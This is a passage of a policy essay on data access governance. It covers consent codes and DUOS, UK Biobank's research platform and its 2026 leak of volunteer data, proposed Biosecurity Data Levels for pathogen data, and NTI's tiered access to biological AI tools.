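Attribute-based access control can work for outsiders too, because the university and the committee vouch for them. The cloud service does not need to contact the university or read the application. dbGaP and the European Genome-phenome Archive, a similar repository, already supported the standard when Voisin and colleagues wrote their paper.

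A valid signature proves where a statement came from and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. If a university keeps a dismissed researcher on its staff list, for example, the issuer will sign a false visa. Visas expire partly for this reason, and an issuer can revoke one early when the person changes jobs. A shorter validity period limits how long an outdated visa works, but the university then has to confirm its staff more often.

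Signed affiliations might have stopped the researcher in China who reportedly faked an American affiliation in 2024, because forging a university's signature is harder than typing a false employer into a form. But a signature would not stop a hostile insider or an attacker who has taken over a real professor's account.

### Writing permitted uses as codes

A Passport can carry a committee's approval, but the committee still has to decide whether to give it. GA4GH's Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the limits in consent forms, is meant to make that decision easier. It had 18 terms in 2023. Some describe the kind of research that participants allowed, and others add conditions. By February 2021, data holders had used it to label more than 200,000 datasets, nearly all of them from a single Japanese network.

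Suppose the participants in a study agreed to diabetes research by non-profit organisations, and the study requires users to have ethics approval. The data holder would label the dataset with the codes DS (disease-specific research), for diabetes, NPU (not-for-profit use only) and IRB (ethics approval required). A university researcher asks to study kidney damage in type 2 diabetes and attaches an ethics approval letter. The rule is

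match = (topic is diabetes or a kind of diabetes) AND (organisation is non-profit) AND (ethics approval attached)

Type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes, a university is normally a non-profit organisation, and the letter is included, so the request matches. The same request from a drug company would fail the second condition. A university's request to study metabolic diseases in general would fail the first, because the participants did not agree to research on all of those diseases. Byun and Li's tree of purposes treats vague requests the same way.

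Software can make these comparisons instantly, but people must first turn the consent form and the research plan into codes, which is harder. A researcher might want to use the diabetes data to see whether a diabetes drug slows dementia. The request matches if the form lists its topic as diabetes, but not if it lists dementia. It may be unclear from the participants' consent form which topic is right, and an applicant who knows how the matching works has a reason to choose diabetes.

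The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to match requests with datasets in this way. Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* explains that the system addresses the committees' question of whether the intended use fits the permitted use. Terra's *Ontology and automation* describes how researchers can also use the codes before applying, to filter out datasets they would not be allowed to use. NIH's genome institute (NHGRI) calls the system semi-automated in *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS* and leaves oversight with NIH's committees.

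Cabili, Lawson and colleagues describe the system and compare its results with committee decisions in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021). They argue that the current review process is so onerous that it holds back research. Matching requests by software could spare committees routine cases and would treat identical requests the same way, which committees may not.

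Comparing software's decisions with a committee's is a good test of whether the software applies consent limits as people do. It is a poor test of whether the software would catch misuse, because it treats the committee's answer as the right one. NIH's committee approved all three of Pesta's requests, so software that always agreed with the committee would have approved them too.

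## UK Biobank: from downloads to a supervised environment

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010, aged 40 to 69. They answered questions about their lives, gave blood and other samples, and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. UK Biobank has every volunteer's whole genome and has finished scanning 100,000 volunteers. *UK Biobank project complete, supports research with 100,000 scans* (Moran, 2025) puts the number of images at a billion. According to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and contributed to over 18,000 peer-reviewed papers.

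Like dbGaP, UK Biobank approves both people and projects. According to a report by its Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026), applicants must be bona fide researchers who want the data for health-related research in the public interest. Their institution must have a track record of such research and be based in a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff also check each researcher's background and affiliation. The institution then signs a three-year Material Transfer Agreement, which forbids it to pass the data on. Companies can apply too, though UK Biobank no longer accepts insurers, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*.

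UK Biobank used to limit each team's data more closely to its approved project. In 2012 it gave each team a specific dataset for a question stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as it produced genetic data on its volunteers, it began to allow exploratory work on broader datasets. It still checks that each team's publications match the approved project and list the registered researchers as authors. In the Pesta case, outside scientists had to do this checking for NIH.

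### From copies to a platform

At first, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers and promised to delete them when the project ended. Most health databases worked this way at the time. UK Biobank began to move away from downloads because of the size of the data. In 2019 Wellcome, a medical research charity, gave it £20 million for a platform to hold the volunteers' genome sequences. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* gives the size of the whole collection as 30 petabytes. Downloading that much at one gigabit per second would take more than seven years.

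The Research Analysis Platform opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. The American company DNAnexus runs it on cloud computers in the UK. It is a kind of trusted research environment, in which researchers rent computing power where the data is stored. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether short sleep predicts dementia. She can fit a statistical model to half a million records without removing them from the platform. She needs to export only an estimate, its margin of error and perhaps a table.

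Until 2024, researchers could download everything except the genome sequences. That May, UK Biobank decided that new projects would have to use the platform, and by the end of August it had marked all its files there as non-downloadable. About 3,000 existing projects kept the copies they had. Some 200 institutions also hold exemptions from the new rule, most of which run to the end of 2026.

The new rule left a gap because it blocked downloads only of the files that UK Biobank had supplied, and researchers still had to take out their results. Someone could alter a supplied file, save it under a new name and download it as a result. UK Biobank's rules and training forbade this, but nobody inspected the files. A stricter environment has an airlock, a holding area where staff or software examine each file before releasing it, as in the proposed environments for pathogen data. UK Biobank estimated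 that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it set out to buy an automated system. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". A month later, people were selling data that they had apparently taken out through this gap.

### The Five Safes

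UK Biobank organises its protections around the Five Safes, a framework that had four safes when the UK's Office for National Statistics first published it in 2003.

| Principle | Question for the data owner | Example at UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Is this user trustworthy? | Staff check that the researcher belongs to a recognised research organisation |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use? | The project must be health research in the public interest |
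| Safe data | What could the data reveal about someone? | UK Biobank blurs faces in brain scans before releasing them |
| Safe settings | Where can the user work with the data? | Genome sequences stay on the platform |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose someone? | A website of summary results must have at least 100 participants in each cell |

Only the checks on people and projects concern who the user is and what the user wants. The controls on data (such as blurring faces), settings and outputs limit what anyone can do after approval, so they can still help when the owner has approved the wrong person or a stranger is using someone else's login.

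How much "safe settings" and "safe outputs" protect data depends on how the data's owner defines them. According to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, "safe settings" originally meant a contract with strict security requirements, and "safe outputs" meant that staff reviewed publications. Both relied on the user's honesty, since a contract does not stop anyone from copying a file, and someone who steals records would not submit them for review. For most of its data before 2024, UK Biobank's only protection that worked without the user's cooperation was removing names and other identifying details before release.

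### Disputed users and purposes

Some disputes concern who should have access. In 2024 a team that promoted racist pseudoscience claimed on film to have obtained UK Biobank data, according to BMJ Group. The claim does not prove that the team had the data, or show whose approval was used to get it. Checking publications would help only if such a group published under the names of registered researchers.

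In 2025 the argument over access was about China, which accounted for one in five successful applications. Intelligence officials expressed concern, though nobody had reported a leak. UK Biobank had encouraged Chinese researchers to apply, including at a meeting it held in Beijing in 2019. Its volunteers had agreed that researchers anywhere in the world could use their data on equal terms. UK Biobank consulted government security advisers about some categories of applicant but, unlike NIH, did not bar Chinese institutions as a group. After press reports on Chinese researchers' use of the data, 166 volunteers withdrew from the study, and 31 withdrew after reports on insurers' use of it.

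Careless researchers with legitimate projects caused a different problem. On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that some had put volunteers' data on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code. Journals often require scientists to publish their code, and a researcher who uploads a whole project folder can include the data by accident. UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal notices to have such data taken down. Its chief executive replied that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years (Collins, 2026). He wrote "unwillingly" because one volunteer had helped the Guardian test whether identification was possible.

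UK Biobank made a course on code-sharing sites compulsory from 31 March and published a tool for checking files, according to its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*. Training may prevent some of these mistakes, but keeping the data on the platform should work better, because researchers can't accidentally share records from their laptops if the records were never stored there.

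### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 seemingly relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer records on individual volunteers, without names or addresses.

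One of the three listings advertised records on all 500,000 people, including their diagnoses. UK Biobank's staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead investigator there said that a postgraduate outside the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Staff traced an extract of another seller's data to Tongji Hospital, where the lead investigator gave a similar account about a temporary employee. The third listing is harder to explain because it showed identifiers from a project run by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital, but the dataset that the seller supplied came from a project at a hospital in Shanghai.

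Ian Murray, the technology minister, had called the episode "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organization", according to TechRadar's *Health data from UK Biobank spotted for sale in China*. If the hospitals' accounts are right, that description was wrong in at least two of the three cases, because UK Biobank had approved the projects and the account holders but not the people who took the data. Stricter vetting of registered researchers would not have screened those people, because they never applied. However, UK Biobank cannot verify these accounts, and a lead investigator has a reason to blame someone outside the project.

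UK Biobank asked the government for help on 20 April, and Alibaba took down the listings. UK Biobank banned the four hospitals and, on 23 April, closed the platform to everyone. It also reported the matter to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, and wrote to about 425,000 volunteers. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing. On 25 April a second anonymous researcher accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches data analysis, of using volunteers' records without permission. Staff could not match the sample they received to a project, but they traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to Soochow University and told the university to have the data removed.

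UK Biobank believes nobody bought data from the three listings. But other people may have obtained some, since its contractor got volunteers' records from one seller and the investigator at Beijing Chao-Yang got a dataset from another. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings, and the independent expert who advised the Oversight Committee thought it might never have learned of them without the tip-off.

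### Checking what leaves

UK Biobank first planned to limit the size of the files that users could take out and to watch exports for suspicious behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *Medical data of half a million Britons on sale in China*. A size limit only crudely separates participants' data from legitimate results. Ten numbers about each of 500,000 people, at four bytes per number, fill only 20 megabytes, while the results of a genetic study can take up far more because they may have a line for each of several million variants.

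The later plan relies on checking result files before researchers can download them. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers to expect a gradual reopening from September, at first without downloads of results. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Only researchers who had completed their training, filed their annual reports and confirmed that they had deleted data from finished projects would regain access. The platform will also require two-factor login and log people out after 15 minutes of inactivity, which makes a login harder to steal but doesn't prevent a researcher from lending one to a colleague.

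The platform was still closed when the September date passed. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform was secure. According to the article, Collins said in October that he was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data.

Output checks would make an incident like the one in April harder to repeat. The Oversight Committee expects them to make it impossible, but a user could still photograph the screen or disguise records as results. Photographing half a million records would take a very long time, though, and an inspector might notice disguised records. The checks apply to whoever is logged in, so they would have obstructed the postgraduate at Second Xiangya just as they would a registered researcher with the same plan.

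### What researchers object to

One objection to the platform is its cost. A laboratory can reuse its own computers for every project, but it has to pay for storage and computing on the platform. UK Biobank gives out computing credits, which Wellcome helps to fund, and Collins, in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, waived the charges while nobody could log in. Supporters reply that the platform helps laboratories that could never have stored the genomes themselves. In DNAnexus' *Innovative cloud based research analysis platform launched to increase scale*, UK Biobank's deputy chief executive said it would "democratise access". DNAnexus was promoting its own product, but the claim is plausible for genome sequences. It is weaker for a laboratory that needs only a few columns of questionnaire answers and already has a computer that can handle them.

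Scientists who study scans objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank agreed and created the exemption process in response. The exemptions let these scientists continue their research but left more copies of the data outside UK Biobank's control.

A supervised environment can also make results harder to reproduce or check, because code written for one company's system may not run elsewhere, and each extra table a journal reviewer requests will have to go through the output check. A scientist who doubts a finding still can't get the data from the original team, since the Material Transfer Agreement already forbade sharing under downloads. But once approved, a second team can run the same code on the same platform, which is probably easier than reconstructing an analysis from another laboratory's files.

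The closure also exposed the weakness of having everyone depend on one system. It stopped analyses midway, and researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conferences and funded projects. UK Biobank has extended all projects by six months, but this does not change universities' thesis deadlines. One scientist, quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that treating every researcher as a risk would "throttle the science", and thought that the Oversight Committee's report had avoided this. That is fair as a judgment of the plan to let analysis continue on a safer platform, but closing the system for more than six months is a serious disruption to add a check that could have been there from the start.

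### Copies outside the platform

UK Biobank can close an account at any time, but it can only ask for a downloaded copy to be deleted. Between 2012 and 2024 it let more than 4,000 projects download data. According to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, about 700 institutions whose agreements have ended have not confirmed that they deleted the data. Even if each institution independently had a 99% chance of having deleted every copy, the chance that all 700 had done so would be less than one in a thousand (0.99⁷⁰⁰). In April 2026, about 1,200 further projects still legitimately held downloaded data.

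The project at Second Xiangya had downloaded data years earlier, and UK Biobank required the lead investigator to delete them and confirm the deletion. That confirmation doesn't prove the data were deleted. UK Biobank has the right to audit, and the committee wants it to use that right. An audit can find a forgotten copy on a university server, but it can't prove that nobody has one on a memory stick at home. In the House of Commons on 23 April, a member of parliament asked how UK Biobank had reassured itself that no further copies existed (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After 12 years of downloads, no data owner could honestly give that assurance.

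UK Biobank also cannot correct data after researchers have downloaded it. When a volunteer withdraws, DNAnexus can remove that person from projects on the platform, and UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* announced enforcement of this from 1 April 2026. Removing the person from downloaded copies depends on each laboratory editing its own files. If new AI models make it easier to identify people from their medical histories, UK Biobank can make the data on its platform less detailed, but it cannot change copies already downloaded.

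Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that review before access is not enough and that oversight should continue for as long as the data are in use. A data owner can oversee use far more effectively when the data are on its own system. Even then, some of the data may leave inside a trained AI model. The Oversight Committee raises this risk, which also led NIH to restrict the sharing of generative models. An output check that looks for rows of medical records would not detect them in a model's weights, so UK Biobank will need either a separate test for models or a ban on exporting them, like the one All of Us has.

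## Biosecurity Data Levels: a proposal to restrict a small part of pathogen data

The owner of a medical database worries that an AI model trained on it might reveal something about a participant. With data on dangerous viruses, the worry is what the model learns to do. A model trained on measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread might learn to predict which other changes would help the virus spread. Removing names from the data does not prevent this.

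*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, February 2026) proposes that governments limit access to the small part of new pathogen data most likely to teach models such skills. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which shares many of its authors, gives the details. The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 for data that anyone may use to BDL-4 for the most hazardous data.

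Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, trace the proposal to the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists debated the safety of combining DNA from different organisms. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they endorsed data controls in general, and the five levels are a later attempt to design them. The endorsements therefore show support for the principle but are little evidence of what virologists think of these particular rules.

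### Why restrict data instead of models

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the Science paper's senior author, explains why the proposal restricts data in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Bioinfohazards*. Academic biologists usually publish their models' weights, so they can't use the safeguards that a company puts around a chatbot. Data can be controlled earlier. Measurements of what a virus does are expensive and require a specialist laboratory, so few groups produce them. If those groups withheld the most hazardous results from anonymous users, other biologists could keep sharing models openly with less risk.

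The levels depend on the distinction between sequence data and functional data. A virus's sequence is the order of the chemical letters in its genome. Functional data record what a particular sequence does, such as how well antibodies still recognise a virus after a change in one of its proteins.

Bloomfield and colleagues assume the notes matter more. Cells and bodies are so complicated that it is hard to tell from a genome alone how easily a virus will spread or how ill it will make people. Pannu says biologists disagree about this, and that some expect a model trained on enough sequences to predict these traits without functional data.

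### The five levels

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything not listed below, which covers most of biology | optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | managed access |
| BDL-2 | how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | identity accreditation |
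| BDL-3 | what makes viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | use approval |
| BDL-4 | which changes make viruses with pandemic potential worse than their natural forms | pre-screening |

The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are separate, so a dataset does not take the level of the laboratory that produced it.

At BDL-1 a user needs an account, and Pannu expects the data provider to check that the user is a legitimate researcher. The provider also logs what each user does and limits how much data they can retrieve in a given time. BDL-2 adds a physical security key and hidden marks in the data that could help trace a leak. At BDL-3 the user needs approval for a particular use and works in a trusted research environment. BDL-4 adds facial recognition and screening before access. Access depends mainly on who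 the user is at the lower levels, and also on the project and its intended use at the upper ones.

Some of the technology on the list is far from ready. One method recognises users by how they type and move the cursor. It might have detected the postgraduate who reportedly used a colleague's login to take UK Biobank's data, but it first needs months of records on each user. Another plants false records that set off an alarm when someone opens them, but an honest researcher could mistakenly base a result on one. BDL-3 also calls for confidential computing, which hides data even from the people who run the computers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* says that keeping data hidden this way throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible". An early version would have to rely on simpler measures, such as approval and output checks.

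Suppose a university laboratory wants to measure how well antibodies from vaccinated people recognise different variants of a respiratory virus, so that it can update the vaccine. The results would link changes in the virus to escape from immunity, which would probably put them at BDL-3. The lead scientist would classify the study before collecting any data, a committee would review the classification, and the results would go into a trusted research environment. A second team could then apply to train a model that selects vaccine targets. It would have to train the model inside that environment and could not take the model's weights out if the data were highly hazardous.

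The reviewers of the second team's application would have a harder job than a data access committee at dbGaP, which can check a proposed use against the terms participants consented to. Viral data has no such terms, so the reviewers would have to judge for themselves whether the project was legitimate and safe, with less written guidance and more room to disagree.

### How much would stay open

The proposal covers only data that scientists have not yet produced. Pannu considers it impossible to remove existing data from the internet. But she expects large new datasets because funders have seen what AI can do in biology. She mentions planned spending by the OpenAI Foundation and the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI systems on large scientific datasets.

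Pannu called 99% "a pretty good guess" for the share of biological data that would remain at BDL-0. She thinks the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories at most. Both figures are estimates because nobody keeps a register of such datasets and private companies rarely disclose theirs.

A share of all data is also a poor measure of the burden on virologists, because a small dataset can be very valuable to the people who need it. GenBank, a public archive of DNA sequences, holds more than 40 petabytes according to Pannu. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, holds less than one terabyte, under a forty-thousandth as much, yet it made AlphaFold, the model that predicts protein structures, possible.

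BDL-1 is also broad, since it could include new sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants. That would cover much of the daily work of veterinary laboratories and crop scientists, who would need an account and be subject to logging and a download limit. The burden on each user would be light, but it would fall on many more people than work in the few dozen laboratories at the top level.

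### What models lose without viral data

The levels make sense only if a model trained without the restricted data is worse at the tasks that cause concern. It might not be, because it could learn general rules of biology from other organisms and use them to infer what the missing data would have taught it.

The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, trained versions with and without viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that the version without them did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA. Its developers, who included Pannu, left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells but kept those that infect bacteria. The model did poorly at predicting how well altered human viruses would function, and Pannu describes its results as "effectively random". The evidence from ESM3 is clearer because its developers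 could compare the two versions. Evo 2 had no unfiltered version, so the difficulty of the tasks may explain some of its poor performance.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison with protein models of many sizes, from 35 million to 3 billion weights. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. Further training has restored some of the lost capability in filtered models, so leaving data out protects less when the same data are freely available.

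All these tests fall far short of designing a virus that could start a pandemic. They also support the lower levels better than the higher ones, because the experiments removed viral sequences and proteins in bulk, and plain sequences belong at BDL-1. The strictest controls apply to functional data, and none of the three comparisons isolates what those data add. Bloomfield's group calls the levels a set of hypotheses for further testing, which seems right. Comparing a model trained on sequences alone with one trained on sequences and functional data would test the ranking directly, but the experiment would itself have to follow the strict controls proposed for functional data.

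### A board, deadlines and appeals

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules for assigning data to levels according to virus family, the property measured and the quantity of data. It would revise the rules regularly as AI and laboratory methods improve.

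The design responds to complaints about earlier systems of research oversight. Under US policy on dual-use research, scientists have to judge whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious, and they can disagree about the same experiment. The board's rules are supposed to leave much less to judgement. But the current definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something. The board would have to replace that phrase with lists and thresholds to achieve its aim.

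The proposal also keeps NIH from being the final judge, because a body that funds research may be too lenient towards it. Lead scientists would still classify their own studies first, and institutional or regional committees would review their classifications, as happens under many existing rules. The board would review only some of the more worrying kinds of experiment.

Researchers would be entitled to a decision by a fixed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. These rules are meant to avoid the slow, opaque decisions that some applicants faced at NIH. The board would still have to set the length of the deadline, which matters because a one-month wait that may be tolerable for a three-year project may be ruinous at the start of an epidemic.

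Private laboratories would have to follow the same rules. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA bind only institutions that accept its grants, and Pannu says that the US government has little legal power to find out what pathogen research private laboratories do. Bloomfield's group suggests that NIH could issue a first version of the rules if Congress is slow. But that version would probably not cover the private laboratories that the government knows least about.

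Someone would also have to pay for the secure computers. Training a large model takes far more computing power than most analyses of health records, and a small virology laboratory could not build a system powerful enough to do it. Under the proposal, Congress would fund a shared platform, and users' fees would cover some of the running costs. Pannu would prefer universities or research collaborations to build the platforms to government standards, because researchers have disliked some government-run platforms. She thinks scientists might welcome a platform that brought scattered datasets together. A shared platform can also close for months, as UK Biobank's did.

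### Can anyone identify the dangerous data?

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that harmful data points probably can't be identified in advance, because it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. By this reasoning, developers could not remove just a few records to stop a model from predicting that a virus will become more virulent while still letting it predict that a vaccine made from a harmless virus is safe. They would have to leave out large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

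The results for filtered models show that developers can remove viral data without harming a model's work on other proteins. But developing safe vaccines and making viruses more dangerous both require knowledge of viruses, so a model trained without that knowledge will be less useful for both. The National Academies are therefore right about models that leave the data out. Tiered access instead lets a vaccine team train on the data in a secure environment and keeps the resulting model there. Whether this works depends on how many vaccine teams the system admits and how quickly.

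The National Academies also advised the US government to watch for datasets that clearly link viral sequences to virulence, and to test what AI models can do once such data exist. Bloomfield and colleagues would put much the same data at the upper levels. The two groups disagree about whether to wait for a worrying result before restricting access. Waiting avoids needless restrictions, but thousands of people may have copied a dataset by the time a test shows that it is dangerous.

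Bloomfield's group itself raises a more serious problem. Several models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, the strict controls on functional data will protect little, and the government will have to choose between accepting the risk and restricting sequences much more tightly. Because sequences are cheap to produce and public health laboratories need to share them quickly, a strict version of BDL-1 would be far more burdensome than the current proposal.

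Recent progress gives some reason to take the proposal seriously. In 2025 the National Academies found that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch. Scientists have since used AI models to design new viruses that infect bacteria, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Designing viruses that infect humans is a different problem, but this progress shows how quickly a judgement about which data are harmless can become outdated.

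### Old data and foreign laboratories

If the controls cover only new data, anyone can still use everything already published. An attacker might learn little more from a new dataset on a virus that scientists have studied for decades. The controls would achieve most where the new data are much better than the old, as with large functional datasets that laboratories produce specifically to train AI models. They would also achieve more if they began sooner, because any data released openly before then would remain permanently unrestricted.

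National borders limit the scheme in a similar way. If an American laboratory restricts access to its results but a laboratory in another country publishes equivalent ones, people everywhere can download those. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that the framework will work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

Pannu is hopeful about this because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which could not aim it or easily protect its own people. China and the United States therefore both have reason to keep such data from terrorists. But this shared interest does not guarantee that every country will accept the burden of restricting its data. A country that left its data open would attract researchers and collaborators while relying on other countries to restrict theirs.

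The proposal is probably aimed at lone attackers and small groups. According to a summary of a RAND study in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, controls on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but states and other well-equipped groups might get round them. Pannu argues that even minor barriers would help, because anyone can now download the data anonymously. That is plausible for an impulsive attacker. But it is hard to estimate how many potential attackers there are, and CGSR (2026), a workshop report from a US security research centre, finds "no good explanation" for why armies and terrorists have used biological agents so rarely.

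Controls could also exclude legitimate researchers abroad. In a passage quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), Bloomfield and colleagues write that governments should not let biosecurity concerns exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. An identity check at BDL-2 could easily exclude them. A virologist at a small hospital may have no official who can vouch for her and no money for a secure platform, even though her hospital may be where a new disease first appears.

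### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to the first months of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of the measurements from that period could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

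Bloomfield and colleagues propose expert panels that could lift restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak, when public health depends on sharing the data immediately. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread. A panel would have had to decide on weak evidence, and a decision might have been needed before it could meet.

The likely delay depends on the data. A new viral genome would be at BDL-1, so a researcher who already had an account could have downloaded it the same day. Anyone without an account would have had to wait for a check, possibly including many hospital laboratories that were trying to develop a test in January 2020. Measurements at the upper levels would have required approval for each use, and that requirement would have lasted about two months if no panel had acted before the declaration in March.

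Pannu points out that designing the vaccine on a computer was fast, and that trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. Speeding up the design stage would therefore save little time, but because the stages follow one another, a vaccine team that waits a week for data at the beginning may still finish a week later. The delay would matter less if the team could begin with the genome and earlier knowledge.

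Much of that knowledge came from research on the related virus that caused the SARS outbreak years before. Scientists already knew that the spike protein on its surface was a good target for a vaccine. If the levels had existed then, some of the SARS data might have been restricted too. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* makes an exception for data on pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. In 2020, that would have covered the new virus but not the SARS virus. The Science paper's wording, "relevant data", is better because a panel could apply it to both.

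If the main teams already had approval, the levels would probably have delayed the first vaccines only a little. They could have done more harm to laboratories that joined the work when the outbreak began. The essay concludes that any exception must take effect without slow deliberation. For example, restrictions could lift automatically when health authorities report a dangerous new human virus, and a panel could restore them later.

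An automatic exception also has a drawback, because nobody can recall data released during an outbreak. Scientists produce an enormous amount of functional data on a virus while it is spreading, so making all of it public would leave much of the most informative data on pandemic viruses outside the controls. A compromise would be to give researchers in any country emergency accounts within hours but keep the most hazardous measurements on the secure platform. This would require staff who could check thousands of new users in a crisis, and the proposal has yet to specify who they would be.

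### Adoption by late 2026

As of late 2026, no government or funder appears to have adopted the five levels. Pannu said in March that she and her colleagues were hopeful policymakers would take up a new idea. Developers who leave viral data out of their models still do so voluntarily, and Pannu told Axios they have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a real risk.

The political setting in the United States is difficult. CGSR reports that the government has stood down several national biosecurity institutions, including the White House's central coordinating functions. The administration's new policy on high-risk biology, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, requires researchers, institutions and agencies to assess the most dangerous work before the government funds it. This can prevent some hazardous data from being created, but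 it does not settle who should see the results of work that goes ahead.

The British government has committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, mostly as access to their models. The lab will first work on detecting threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to an announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

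CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, has come closest to adopting the proposal. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe an AI platform that will bring together pathogen data and design tools to speed up vaccine development. CEPI plans to tier access by the dual-use risk of the data or tool, with stricter verification for riskier ones. The plan does not use the BDL names, and technical work on the platform has only just begun.

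CEPI has to address access for foreign researchers directly, because it wants responsible users everywhere to be able to get the data, especially during outbreaks. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 said that a body representing the users should decide whom to trust and should take local circumstances into account. CEPI also wants clear criteria in place before an outbreak. A hospital laboratory could then get approved early, when a delay of a few weeks would do much less harm.

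## The NTI framework: matching checks on users to the risk of a biological AI tool

Restricting new pathogen data limits what future models can learn, but it does not affect tools that biologists have already trained. According to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), most people can use powerful biological AI models without facing any safeguard. NTI is a non-profit in Washington that also works on biological threats. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose that developers decide who may use such a tool based on how much it could help someone cause harm and how much of it they hand over.

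### Four risk levels and two forms of access

A developer can release a model's code, training data and weights separately. The code shows how the model works, which may be all a journal needs to judge whether the method is new. The code and weights together are the finished model. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent one. A developer who withholds only the weights is therefore relying on the cost of training to stop others from doing so, which protects a very large model much better than a small one.

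Carter and Butchello compare releasing the full model with offering it through an API, without handing over the weights. They recommend admitting these users:

| Risk level of the tool | Full model (code, data and weights) | API with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | everyone | everyone |
| 2, low | identifiable, legitimate users | everyone |
| 3, medium | identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | identifiable, legitimate users |
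| 4, high | identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Users who access a tool through an API need a check one level lower than users who receive its weights, so API access to a high-risk tool requires the same check as access to the weights of a medium-risk tool.

A model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules is an example of a very low-risk tool. A general model trained on sequences from many forms of life is low-risk if nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory. The medium-risk example is a tool that designs variants of adeno-associated virus (which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells) to escape existing immunity. The high-risk example is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different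 variants do.

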